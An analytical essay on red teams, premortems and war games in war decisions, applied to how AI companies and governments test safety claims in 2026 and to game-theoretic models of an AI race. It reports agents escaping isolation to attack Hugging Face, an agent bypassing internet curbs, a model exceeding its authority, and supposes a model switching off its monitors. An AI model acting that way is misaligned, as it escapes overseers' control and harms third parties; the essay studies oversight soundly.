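Some people warned about the occupation. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the head of the Army, told a Senate committee that it might take several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, called such estimates "wildly off the mark". No formal review required anyone to answer these individual warnings before the invasion could start. The post-war plan would also have been hard to review, because the Pentagon set up its office for running Iraq only two months before the war. A devil's advocate or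 red team needs a plan detailed enough to criticise, and the lack of one should have counted as an objection.

Sir John Chilcot's 2016 report on Britain's part in the Iraq War found the government's preparations for the aftermath wholly inadequate. It noted that officials had identified risks such as internal strife before the invasion, so the government had warnings that it failed to act on. Chilcot's main lesson was that every aspect of an intervention should be "calculated, debated and challenged with the utmost rigour".

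The Ministry of Defence responded in 2018 with *The Good Operation*, a handbook for people planning military operations. It gives them questions to ask at each stage and encourages "reasonable challenge" to their superiors. The handbook may help officials speak up, since they can cite it when they object. It does less to stop a minister who hears objections and goes ahead anyway, which was closer to the problem in 2003.

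### The bin Laden raid

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Shortly before President Obama had to decide whether to order a raid, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, Michael Leiter, asked for a red team. A few analysts who had not worked on the case spent a couple of days looking for other explanations of the evidence.

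The red team did not find a better explanation, but its members were less confident than the CIA's team that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. The journalists Peter Bergen and Mark Bowden have reconstructed the estimates in their books on the raid. The officer leading the search put the chance that he was there at about 95%, and many of her colleagues said about 80%. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60%, and the lowest estimate on the red team was about 40%. Morell told Obama that the circumstantial case for Iraq having weapons of mass destruction had been stronger than the case for bin Laden being in the compound.

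Obama concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty and approved the raid anyway. He later complained that the percentages had disguised uncertainty rather than giving him useful information. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser disagreed, arguing in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015) that a president facing a single decision needs to combine the estimates into one overall probability. The simple average of the four figures above is 69%. Averaging could not correct a misreading common to all four estimates, so it helped to have people look for another explanation.

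The red team reached the third of the five steps at most. It may have lowered the president's confidence, but it did not change his decision. If a raid is worthwhile with a 50% chance that the target is there, lowering the estimate from 80% to 50% need not change the decision. Bin Laden was in the compound, but one event can't show that 95% was a better estimate than 60%.

A challenge to America's own plan probably affected the outcome more. Obama asked whether the team could fight its way out if Pakistani forces arrived, and the planners added helicopters. During the raid, one of the two helicopters carrying the team crashed in the compound, and a reserve aircraft helped to take the men home. Obama's question resembled the kind used in a premortem. The planners could change the plan in response without anyone having to lose an argument, because the raid still went ahead.

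### What war games can show

A war game can show that something is possible. Van Riper's attack showed that a weaker navy could hurt the fleet. War games are much worse at showing how likely something is, because the result of a single game depends on who played and what the controllers allowed. A decision made an hour earlier or later might have led to a different ending.

A war game's warnings are more credible when repeated games produce similar ones. The Pentagon ran the SIGMA games from 1962 to 1967 with different scenarios and players, and Schneider and Ganz found their warnings remarkably consistent. However, the games were not independent tests, because the players were all officials from the same government with similar information about North Vietnam. Schneider and Ganz also chose to write about SIGMA because it turned out to be right. Finding out how far to trust war games would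 require collecting many of them, including the forgotten ones, and comparing their results with what happened.

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Kesten Green gave people disguised descriptions of six real conflicts and asked them to predict how each one ended. People who only thought about the conflicts were right 28% of the time, and experts in game theory were right 37% of the time. When people acted out the opposing sides, 64% of their endings matched the real ones. This suggests that taking turns to respond to an opponent helps people foresee outcomes that are hard to work out alone. But most of the conflicts were much simpler than a war, and each had only a few possible endings.

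War games may also be a neglected way to study how one's own side would behave. In the SIGMA games, the players on the American (Blue) side kept bombing although it wasn't working, and Ford notes that the real air campaign later resembled theirs. The games had predicted the American government's behaviour as well as North Vietnam's. A leader who doubts Ball's warning that a government can't be sure of choosing when to stop escalating could watch what his own advisers do in a game when the first attack fails.

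War games are less reliable about how the public will react, because players in a closed room don't have to face protesters or an election. Two CIA officers who took part in SIGMA I-64, a four-day game, wrote that the players had seriously underestimated the influence of American and world opinion, but they got no reaction.

In *Overconfidence in wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues had volunteers lead imaginary countries in a dispute over newly discovered diamonds. The players could negotiate, arm or fight. Before playing, they predicted how well they would do compared with the others. On average they overestimated how well they would do, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack.

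This is the most direct experimental link between overconfidence and a decision to use force, but it is a correlation. Aggressive people might also tend to be optimistic, in which case making them less optimistic would not stop them from attacking. An experiment could test this by having some players do a premortem first and comparing how often the two groups attack. Lower confidence could also have drawbacks. *Fortune Favours the Bold* accepts that overconfidence makes war look less damaging and more rewarding, but reports that overconfident states in its computer model can gain an advantage from it.

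### Wars that did not happen

If an objection persuades a leader not to start a war, there is usually no war to study. Suppose 40 governments consider an attack, someone raises a serious objection in each case, and the objection persuades 20 of them to drop the idea. Historians then write about the 20 wars, and in every one the leader ignored an objection. A reader of those histories would conclude that objections never work, even though they worked in half the cases.

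Even in the Vietnam case, some successes are easy to miss. In the autumn of 1964 Johnson refused several times to retaliate for attacks by communist forces. On 1 November they raided an airfield near Saigon and destroyed five American bombers. The Joint Chiefs wanted to bomb the North, but Johnson set up a working group instead. If he had kept refusing, few people today would know about these decisions or ask whether Ball had influenced them.

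An American war in Vietnam in 1954 is a better candidate for one that an objection helped to prevent. Eisenhower considered intervening to save a French garrison under siege at Dien Bien Phu. General Matthew Ridgway, then head of the Army, sent specialists to study ports, roads, disease and the climate there, and reported that a ground war would take a very large force and an enormous supply effort. Eisenhower did not intervene. Ridgway had the staff to assess what his own side would need and the rank to deliver that assessment.

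In his memoir, *Soldier* (1956), Ridgway gave the report much of the credit. He may have overstated his influence, since Eisenhower also wanted support from Congress and from Britain, and Britain refused. Dissenters who prevailed have as much reason to exaggerate their influence as officers who remember their correct warnings. The missing cases could therefore make objections look weaker than they are if one counts wars, or stronger if one reads memoirs.

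Governments could reduce the problem by keeping a record of every serious proposal to use force, including the objections to it and what the leader decided. Researchers could then compare the proposals that went ahead with those that did not, and count how often leaders changed their minds after an objection.

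## How AI companies and governments now test their safety claims

A company that races to build advanced AI is betting, as President Johnson did in Vietnam, that it can control what it starts. By late 2026, company staff, board members, outside researchers and government institutes were checking parts of that judgement. Almost all of them were asking whether a particular model or safeguard was good enough, and very few had the job of asking whether the race itself was a good idea.

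### Tests inside the companies

Red-teaming at an AI company usually means attacking a model. Testers try to get around its safeguards or make it help with something dangerous, and the developers then fix what they can. Governments also red-team models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements under which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test the company's systems.

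An assigned objector is at less of a disadvantage in AI safety testing than in a cabinet meeting. If a tester gets a model to do something it should refuse, the developers can repeat the attack themselves, so it hardly matters that finding faults was the tester's job. A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the model may be safe or the testers may not have tried hard enough.

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide in advance which results should hold a model back. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model as High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and as Critical if it could open up new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good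 enough.

OpenAI also writes safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) presents outside assessments of models in training and internal use as a complement to these cases. A safety case gives critics definite claims to attack, which Israel's reviewers often lacked. But the people who write it usually want the model to pass, so its value as a check depends heavily on whether anyone else tries to refute it.

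Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that when OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cyber capability, its framework had no safeguards for models with that rating. OpenAI had to work out the standard for a model it already planned to release, whereas a year earlier it could have set one without knowing which product it might delay.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company, can delay or halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is better evidence than a policy document because it describes a power the committee has used. Judging how selective the committee is would also require the number of releases it reviewed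 and its reasons for requesting the two delays.

The group Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can keep up. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public sign that they have their own staff. In September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board.

Anthropic has something closer to Israel's review department. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which Evan Hubinger introduced publicly in January 2024, tries to show how the company's alignment methods could fail. (Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend.) In its first major paper, the team and its collaborators planted hidden harmful behaviour in models and found that standard safety training often failed to remove it. The team later reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage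 the company's work.

Israel's reviewers struggled to examine their own army, partly because they lacked expertise. Anthropic's team doesn't have that problem, since its members do the same kind of research as the people they criticise. They can also run experiments, whereas an intelligence officer could only write a paper. But they are still Anthropic employees, and they examine its methods rather than its reasons for building more powerful models.

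Anthropic also publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, and provides for outside reviews of them. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors, the power to request such a review and to approve the reviewers. The Trust's approval gives some protection against a hand-picked panel like Team B. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has separate sections on selecting reviewers and the access they get.

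### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made the same promise, offering "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator can follow a model's development and ask why staff made a decision, whereas an outside tester may see only the finished model.

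Anthropic gave employee-level access to a six-person team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Security specialists interviewed in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026) mostly welcomed the step. But one of them, Jacob Krell, argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because that level of access gives the team more documents than it can read.

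Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026), Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator who hopes for more work has a reason to act like a yes-man and avoid upsetting the client. Anthropic says it is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

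OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November 2026:

- Apollo Research will test whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success.
- Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
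- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

These terms give the assessors less access than an employee has. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week pilot. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessors'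 teams.

Readers might discount Mother Jones' tone because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors and OpenAI described most of these limits in their own announcements. OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. This is a reasonable defence of starting small, but it doesn't reconcile the pilot with Altman's promise.

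Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI attests that the information is correct or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo negotiated the right to say when OpenAI refuses to attest and to explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may have an innocent reason to refuse, such as protecting a trade secret, so a refusal would be only weak evidence that something is wrong. Even so, readers will be able to tell which areas Apollo checked and which it couldn't.

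In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. Transluce may come closer in early 2027, when it and OpenAI hope to run a second assessment that would include how test results affect release decisions. That would examine how objections influence decisions, where the wider evidence about challenge mechanisms is thinnest.

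### Accords and audit laws

Most of these checks are voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 committing them to independent external auditors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its new assessments support that commitment. According to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the accord left open who should fund the evaluators, what access they should get and who they should report to.

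In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Audits will no longer be voluntary for these developers, though they will still commission the auditors themselves.

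A compliance audit can be only as demanding as the rules it checks, and companies write many of those rules themselves. California can penalise developers under SB 53 for breaking their own published frameworks. To meet this law and European rules, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). It covers released models, and internal ones only in some cases, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers both. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document watered-down. OpenAI (2026) replies in effect that the Preparedness Framework remains its foundation and includes practices beyond what the law requires. Both can be right, but a company has less reason to fear breaking promises that carry no penalty.

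Auditors also need tests that a company can't prepare for. MINT Research describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, so its developers could not tune a model to pass them. Google DeepMind staff expect hiding the prompts to matter most in cybersecurity tests and tests run by governments.

| Challenger | Claim tested | Who appoints and pays | Access | Power to stop |
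|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards match a model's capabilities | OpenAI | Internal test results | Advises company leaders |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Safety processes and releases are adequate | The nonprofit's board; the company must provide resources | Can ask for information | Can delay or halt a release |
| Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team | Anthropic's alignment methods work | Anthropic | An employee's | None |
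| Reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic describes its risks correctly | Anthropic selects; the Trust approves | The reports, on terms set by the policy | None |
| Accenture and METR at Anthropic | Safety practices are sound | Anthropic chooses, and pays Accenture | Comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic | None |
| Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | Particular claims about alignment, monitoring and tests | OpenAI chooses | Selected models, data and staff | None |
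| US and UK government institutes | Models and safeguards withstand attack | Governments | By voluntary agreement | None under the agreements |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Safety controls work | The companies choose | Left to the companies | None |
| Auditors under Illinois law, from 2028 | The developer complies with its obligations | The developer commissions them | Audits have not begun | They report; the developer publishes a summary |

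In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger checks than these, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026). He proposed mandatory outside testing and a government agency, similar to the American aviation regulator, that could block or withdraw a dangerous model. Nearly every challenger in the table lacks the power to block a decision. The agency's authority would also extend to Anthropic's rivals.

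### The attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and around 700 took part in the attack.

According to Not For Private Gain's account of what OpenAI disclosed, the company had several earlier chances to stop the agents. In May, a team noticed agents exchanging messages but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber tests.

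People inside OpenAI saw the warning signs, but the tests continued. Monitors that read the models' written reasoning were not running during these tests. OpenAI realised its own models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had made it public and reported it to the authorities.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced new safeguards and a revision of its Preparedness Framework. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, reported a two-week pause in training models for release. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

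An accident was probably the main reason OpenAI slowed down, but OpenAI also cited its preliminary finding, from planned tests under the framework, that Astra might have Critical cyber capability. The accident and the finding came within weeks of each other, so it is hard to say how far OpenAI would have slowed for the test results alone. The events of June suggest that it needed the accident to slow down, since milder signs of trouble from its agents had not stopped the tests.

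Outside investigators had little to do with the decision to slow down. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August, after OpenAI had announced its pause. They had so much material that they had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they described these agents as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Their report was valuable because it gave the public an account that did not come from OpenAI alone, but they were investigating a past failure.

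A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that an agent in training had got around limits on its internet access. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents involving US government websites, so in both accounts OpenAI was responding to something that had already gone wrong.

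### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The best example from 2026 of an arranged test changing a decision came days later. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests.

If the report is right, a planned test changed a decision, which is the fourth of the five steps from objection to outcome. But the executives may have taken the result more seriously because they had just seen, in the summer's accidents, what can happen when agents exceed their limits. Before July, they might have treated the same result as a fault to fix after the release, much as they treated the warning signs in June.

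Shelving the model was also a limited concession. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and a company that holds back a release can still use the model internally or train its successor. The decision is evidence that OpenAI will give up a product launch after a bad test result, but a test of one model can't show whether the company would let competitors get ahead.

### Staff who object

Some of the objections in 2026 came from employees who had not been assigned to object. According to the CNBC report, researchers left Anthropic and warned of existential threats before Amodei called for a slower pace in September. Their departures may have influenced him, but the recent attack on Hugging Face had also given him reason to worry. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before that attack, but the timing alone is little evidence of why he left.

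Colleagues can't easily dismiss a resignation as playing a part, because the person gives up a job to make the point. Resigning also avoids the "effectiveness" trap that Thomson described, in which dissenters keep quiet to preserve their influence. But the dissenter won't be at the next meeting to object. If a company loses its most worried employees, the remaining staff may agree more often, and its leaders will then learn less from that agreement.

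In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes their account, and outsiders can't judge it without seeing what the three shared.

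The dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking, whichever side is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. The embedded assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that interviews with staff "help you find your blind spots". If staff fear that a conversation could end their careers, assessors will learn mostly what the company chooses to show them.

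California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced AI models to retaliate against employees whose job is to manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so a researcher who reports a danger to METR may have less protection than one who goes to the attorney general, though METR would probably understand the technical problem sooner.

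### Whether the model is safe and whether the race is sound

Current checks are far from testing a strategy, as the remits of OpenAI's four assessors show. Apollo, for example, will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that anyone monitoring their reasoning would detect it. All four could be true of a model that OpenAI should still not have hurried to build, perhaps because doing so pushed a less careful rival to cut corners.

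Anthropic once had a rule that came closer to limiting the race between AI companies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) explains that earlier versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and that Anthropic committed to pausing development if it lacked those safeguards. The company changed this commitment in February 2026, and *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

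Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He questions the value of such commitments when other developers aren't keeping similar ones, and thinks some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. He is enthusiastic about the risk reports and the move towards outside review. A commenter on the post's LessWrong version objected that Anthropic's employees had repeatedly presented the policy to him as an explicit commitment he should hold the company to.

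Karnofsky has a point, because a promise that a company would break under pressure gives false reassurance. But the change makes Anthropic's decision to pause depend more on what it believes about its rivals. If it believes a pause would let a reckless rival take the lead, it may go ahead even after a bad test result, much as Johnson sent troops because he thought withdrawing would be worse.

In that case, the evaluators could do their job perfectly and change nothing. The belief about the rival most needs checking, and a model test does not cover it. The open questions are whether the rival would really get ahead during a pause, whether it is more reckless, and whether it might slow down too if the company did.

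OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. OpenAI thus promises to examine its belief about a rival, but it would be checking its own claim.

METR came closer to testing the strategy when it studied how fast Anthropic is developing AI. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic let METR interview its researchers and see internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR concluded in November that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier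 rate and reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

This matters to the race because faster development leaves less time for safety work to catch up. It is also plainly an own-side assessment. Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down while his own company was speeding up. Outsiders could now roughly estimate that speedup, which no test of a single model would have revealed.

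Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the company's heavy redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would help others go faster. That is a serious argument, but the redactions covered some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk, so readers have to take part of its conclusion on trust.

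Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks the report shows that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold its own policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised another report on where the company stands. If Anthropic agrees with Cotra, the more important test will be whether it changes what it does.

Companies have a good practical reason to mostly test their models rather than their decision to race. Researchers can attack a model a thousand times and count the failures, but nobody can rerun the AI race with different strategies. Testing models also prevents harm whether or not the race is wise, so a company that has decided to compete should still check its products.

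In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California's attorney general accused OpenAI of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and cited 80 incidents as evidence of a loss of control. These are allegations, and he has an interest in making the strongest case he can. But a court can compel the company to produce documents and witnesses, which its invited assessors cannot.

In its Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain has asked what the company has done to prepare for this. An assessor could ask which rivals would qualify, who would decide, and whether staff have ever rehearsed the decision, but none of OpenAI's four assessors has been given that task.

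## Could such devices test the belief that a race to advanced AI can be run safely?

"We can race safely" is too vague to test. A challenger would have to break it into specific claims, some about their own side and some about the rival, and find out which ones the decision depends on. Correcting an overconfident estimate of safety may not change the decision if the leader thinks a rival's victory would be almost as bad as a catastrophe.

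### Five claims

The belief usually combines five claims:

1. We can gain a lead over our rivals.
2. We can spend that lead on safety.
3. If the technology is dangerous, we will find out in time.
4. We would then stop.
5. A rival's success would be worse than ours.

Leaders have asserted most of these in public. The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", which assumes they can win it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that keeping advanced chips from autocracies would give democracies a buffer to "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI recommended releasing AI through "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", which works only if early mistakes are visible and survivable. A year later he wrote in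 the Washington Post that either a democratic or an authoritarian vision of AI would prevail, with "no third option".

Leaders have been more cautious about promising to stop. OpenAI's framework requires the company to have safeguards while developing a Critical model, but Anthropic withdrew its clearest promise to pause in February 2026.

| Claim | Mostly a judgement about | A question that could count against it | Suitable challenge |
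|---|---|---|---|
| We can gain a lead | Both sides | How long would the lead last if a rival stole the model? | A red team playing the rival |
| We can spend it on safety | One's own side | How many months and staff has the leader set aside? | A premortem on the schedule |
| We will find out in time | One's own side | How often do monitors catch planted misbehaviour? | Red-teaming of models and monitors |
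| We would then stop | One's own side | Has the organisation ever stopped when it meant losing ground? | A war game or a drill |
| A rival's success would be worse | The rival | What would the rival do with a safe, powerful AI? | Specialists who disagree about the rival |

Anyone who claims to be in the lead should name the rivals who are behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace people at most intellectual work. Several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to compete at the frontier today, so the number overstates the competition. But a project that is ahead of one careful rival may still be racing another that neglects safety.

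Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the claim that a lead can be used for safety work. They use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as an AI's capability stays within the range its developer knows how to handle. Racing gives researchers less time with each generation of models, so they know less about safety when the next one arrives. If they need 18 months to learn to control a certain kind of model and the race allows 12, a six-month lead would make up the difference only if the leader waited the full six months. Racing also gives a company better models to study and more money for safety research, which could offset some of the lost time.

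### Multiplying the claims

If each of the five claims has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A leader who is fairly confident of each claim can therefore still have good reason to doubt the plan as a whole.

The five claims may not be independent, which could make the chance that all of them are true much higher or lower. A well-run company is probably better at both noticing danger and stopping, so those two claims may fail together. If all five always failed together, the chance that they are all true would be 80%. But one claim can also make another less likely. For example, a leader who greatly dreads a rival's success is less likely to stop. If no two claims ever failed together, the five 20% chances of failure would add up to 100%, so one claim would always fail. Multiplying the probabilities is correct even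 without independence if each 80% is the chance that a claim is true *given* that the earlier ones are.

The 33% also differs from the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, because advanced AI may turn out to be easy to control, in which case nobody will need to stop. A challenger can make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps, so he should divide the alternative into steps too. Holding back also depends on several claims, such as that a rival won't use the time to take the lead.

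### A short premortem on "we would then stop"

Suppose that it is 2029. A company's tests showed that its newest model had tried to switch off its monitors, and the company did not stop. A premortem team might give these reasons:

- The rule said to stop if the risk was "serious", and the managers responsible for the launch decided that it wasn't.
- Engineers were using the model to repair the fault, so stopping would have delayed the repair.
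- A rival announced a similar model the same week.
- The government had funded the project and did not want to admit a mistake.
- The employees most likely to object had resigned a year earlier.
- Nobody had practised stopping, and the staff were unsure who could order it.

The company controls most of these and could check several now. It could put a number in the rule, name the person who gives the order and hold a drill. The list doesn't show how likely the failure is, and a drill would be better evidence of that. If the company took three weeks to shut down a model in a drill with nothing at stake, its promise to stop at once would be hard to believe.

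### When a better estimate would change the choice

Whether racing is the better choice depends on how much a side values a safe win by its rival. Suppose a safe win for one's own side scores 1, a safe win for the rival scores v, and a catastrophe scores 0. If a race ends safely with probability p and each side wins half the time, racing has an expected score of p × (0.5 + 0.5v). If one's own side holds back, the rival wins and is safe with probability 0.8, so the expected score is 0.8v. Racing is the better choice when p is greater than 1.6v ÷ (1 + v).

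| Value of a safe win by the rival (v) | Racing pays if its chance of ending safely is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 53% |
| 0.75 | 69% |
| 1 | 80% |

A leader might think a race has a 70% chance of ending safely until a red team convinces him that the chance is 40%. If he puts v at 0.5, the value of racing falls from about 0.53 to 0.30. Holding back is worth 0.40, so he should now hold back. If he puts v at 0.1, he should still race even though the red team has corrected a serious mistake, because racing is worth 0.22 and holding back 0.08. President Johnson was in much the same position over Vietnam.

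A challenge must therefore test beliefs about the rival as well as the safety estimate. "A rival's success would be worse" can mean that the rival is careless, or that it would be careful and use its AI to dominate everyone else. If the rival's chance of being safe were 0.4 rather than 0.8, every threshold in the table would halve. An expert on the rival's laboratories could help estimate that chance, but v depends on the aims of the rival's government and how much harm they would do.

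The calculation also assumes that the rival keeps racing if one's own side holds back. Suppose instead there is a 50% chance that the rival would slow down too, and that a slower contest would have a 90% chance of ending safely, with each side equally likely to win. With v at 0.1, holding back is then worth about 0.29 instead of 0.08, and racing is the better choice only if it has more than a 52% chance of ending safely. So even a leader who dreads a rival's victory has good reason to find out whether the rival would slow down.

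Challenging a leader's view of the rival could also make a race more likely, because a panel like Team B might persuade the leader to lower v.

### What happens when both sides reason this way

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. When μ is small, cutting safety is the main way to get ahead. If a rival wins and its AI is safe, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. This payoff is v in the calculation above.

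Suppose n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety, s, slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ times the cut. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, where e is enmity. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the cut makes those wins slightly less safe. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ ÷ (e × n). If that exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety. With two teams and μ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% at an enmity of 0.5 and 72% at an enmity of 0.9.

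Enmity therefore makes a leader willing to race at worse odds, and in this model it also worsens the odds. If a challenger showed both sides that they had exaggerated how bad the other's success would be, they might be less eager to race and more careful if they did. But enmity in the model is a true preference, and a challenger cannot remove it if the two sides really do want incompatible things.

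In the model, teams are safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. In the example with high enmity, making every team's capability public raises the chance of disaster from 72% to 81%. Outside evaluators who publish how fast a company is progressing could therefore push its rivals to cut corners.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) suggests the opposite for firms that have agreed to limit their pace. A firm whose internal progress stays hidden for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break the agreement. Publicity about progress may therefore be harmful in an open race but useful once there is an agreement to enforce. Until then, evaluators might do better to publish their findings about safeguards and be more careful with their findings about capability.

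A government that corrects its own beliefs may need its rival to do the same. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each decide whether to accelerate. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 40. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, a gain of 0.3 × 60 = 18. Any acceleration also harms both countries. If both put that harm at 10, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each will accelerate whatever the other does, although both would be better off holding back.

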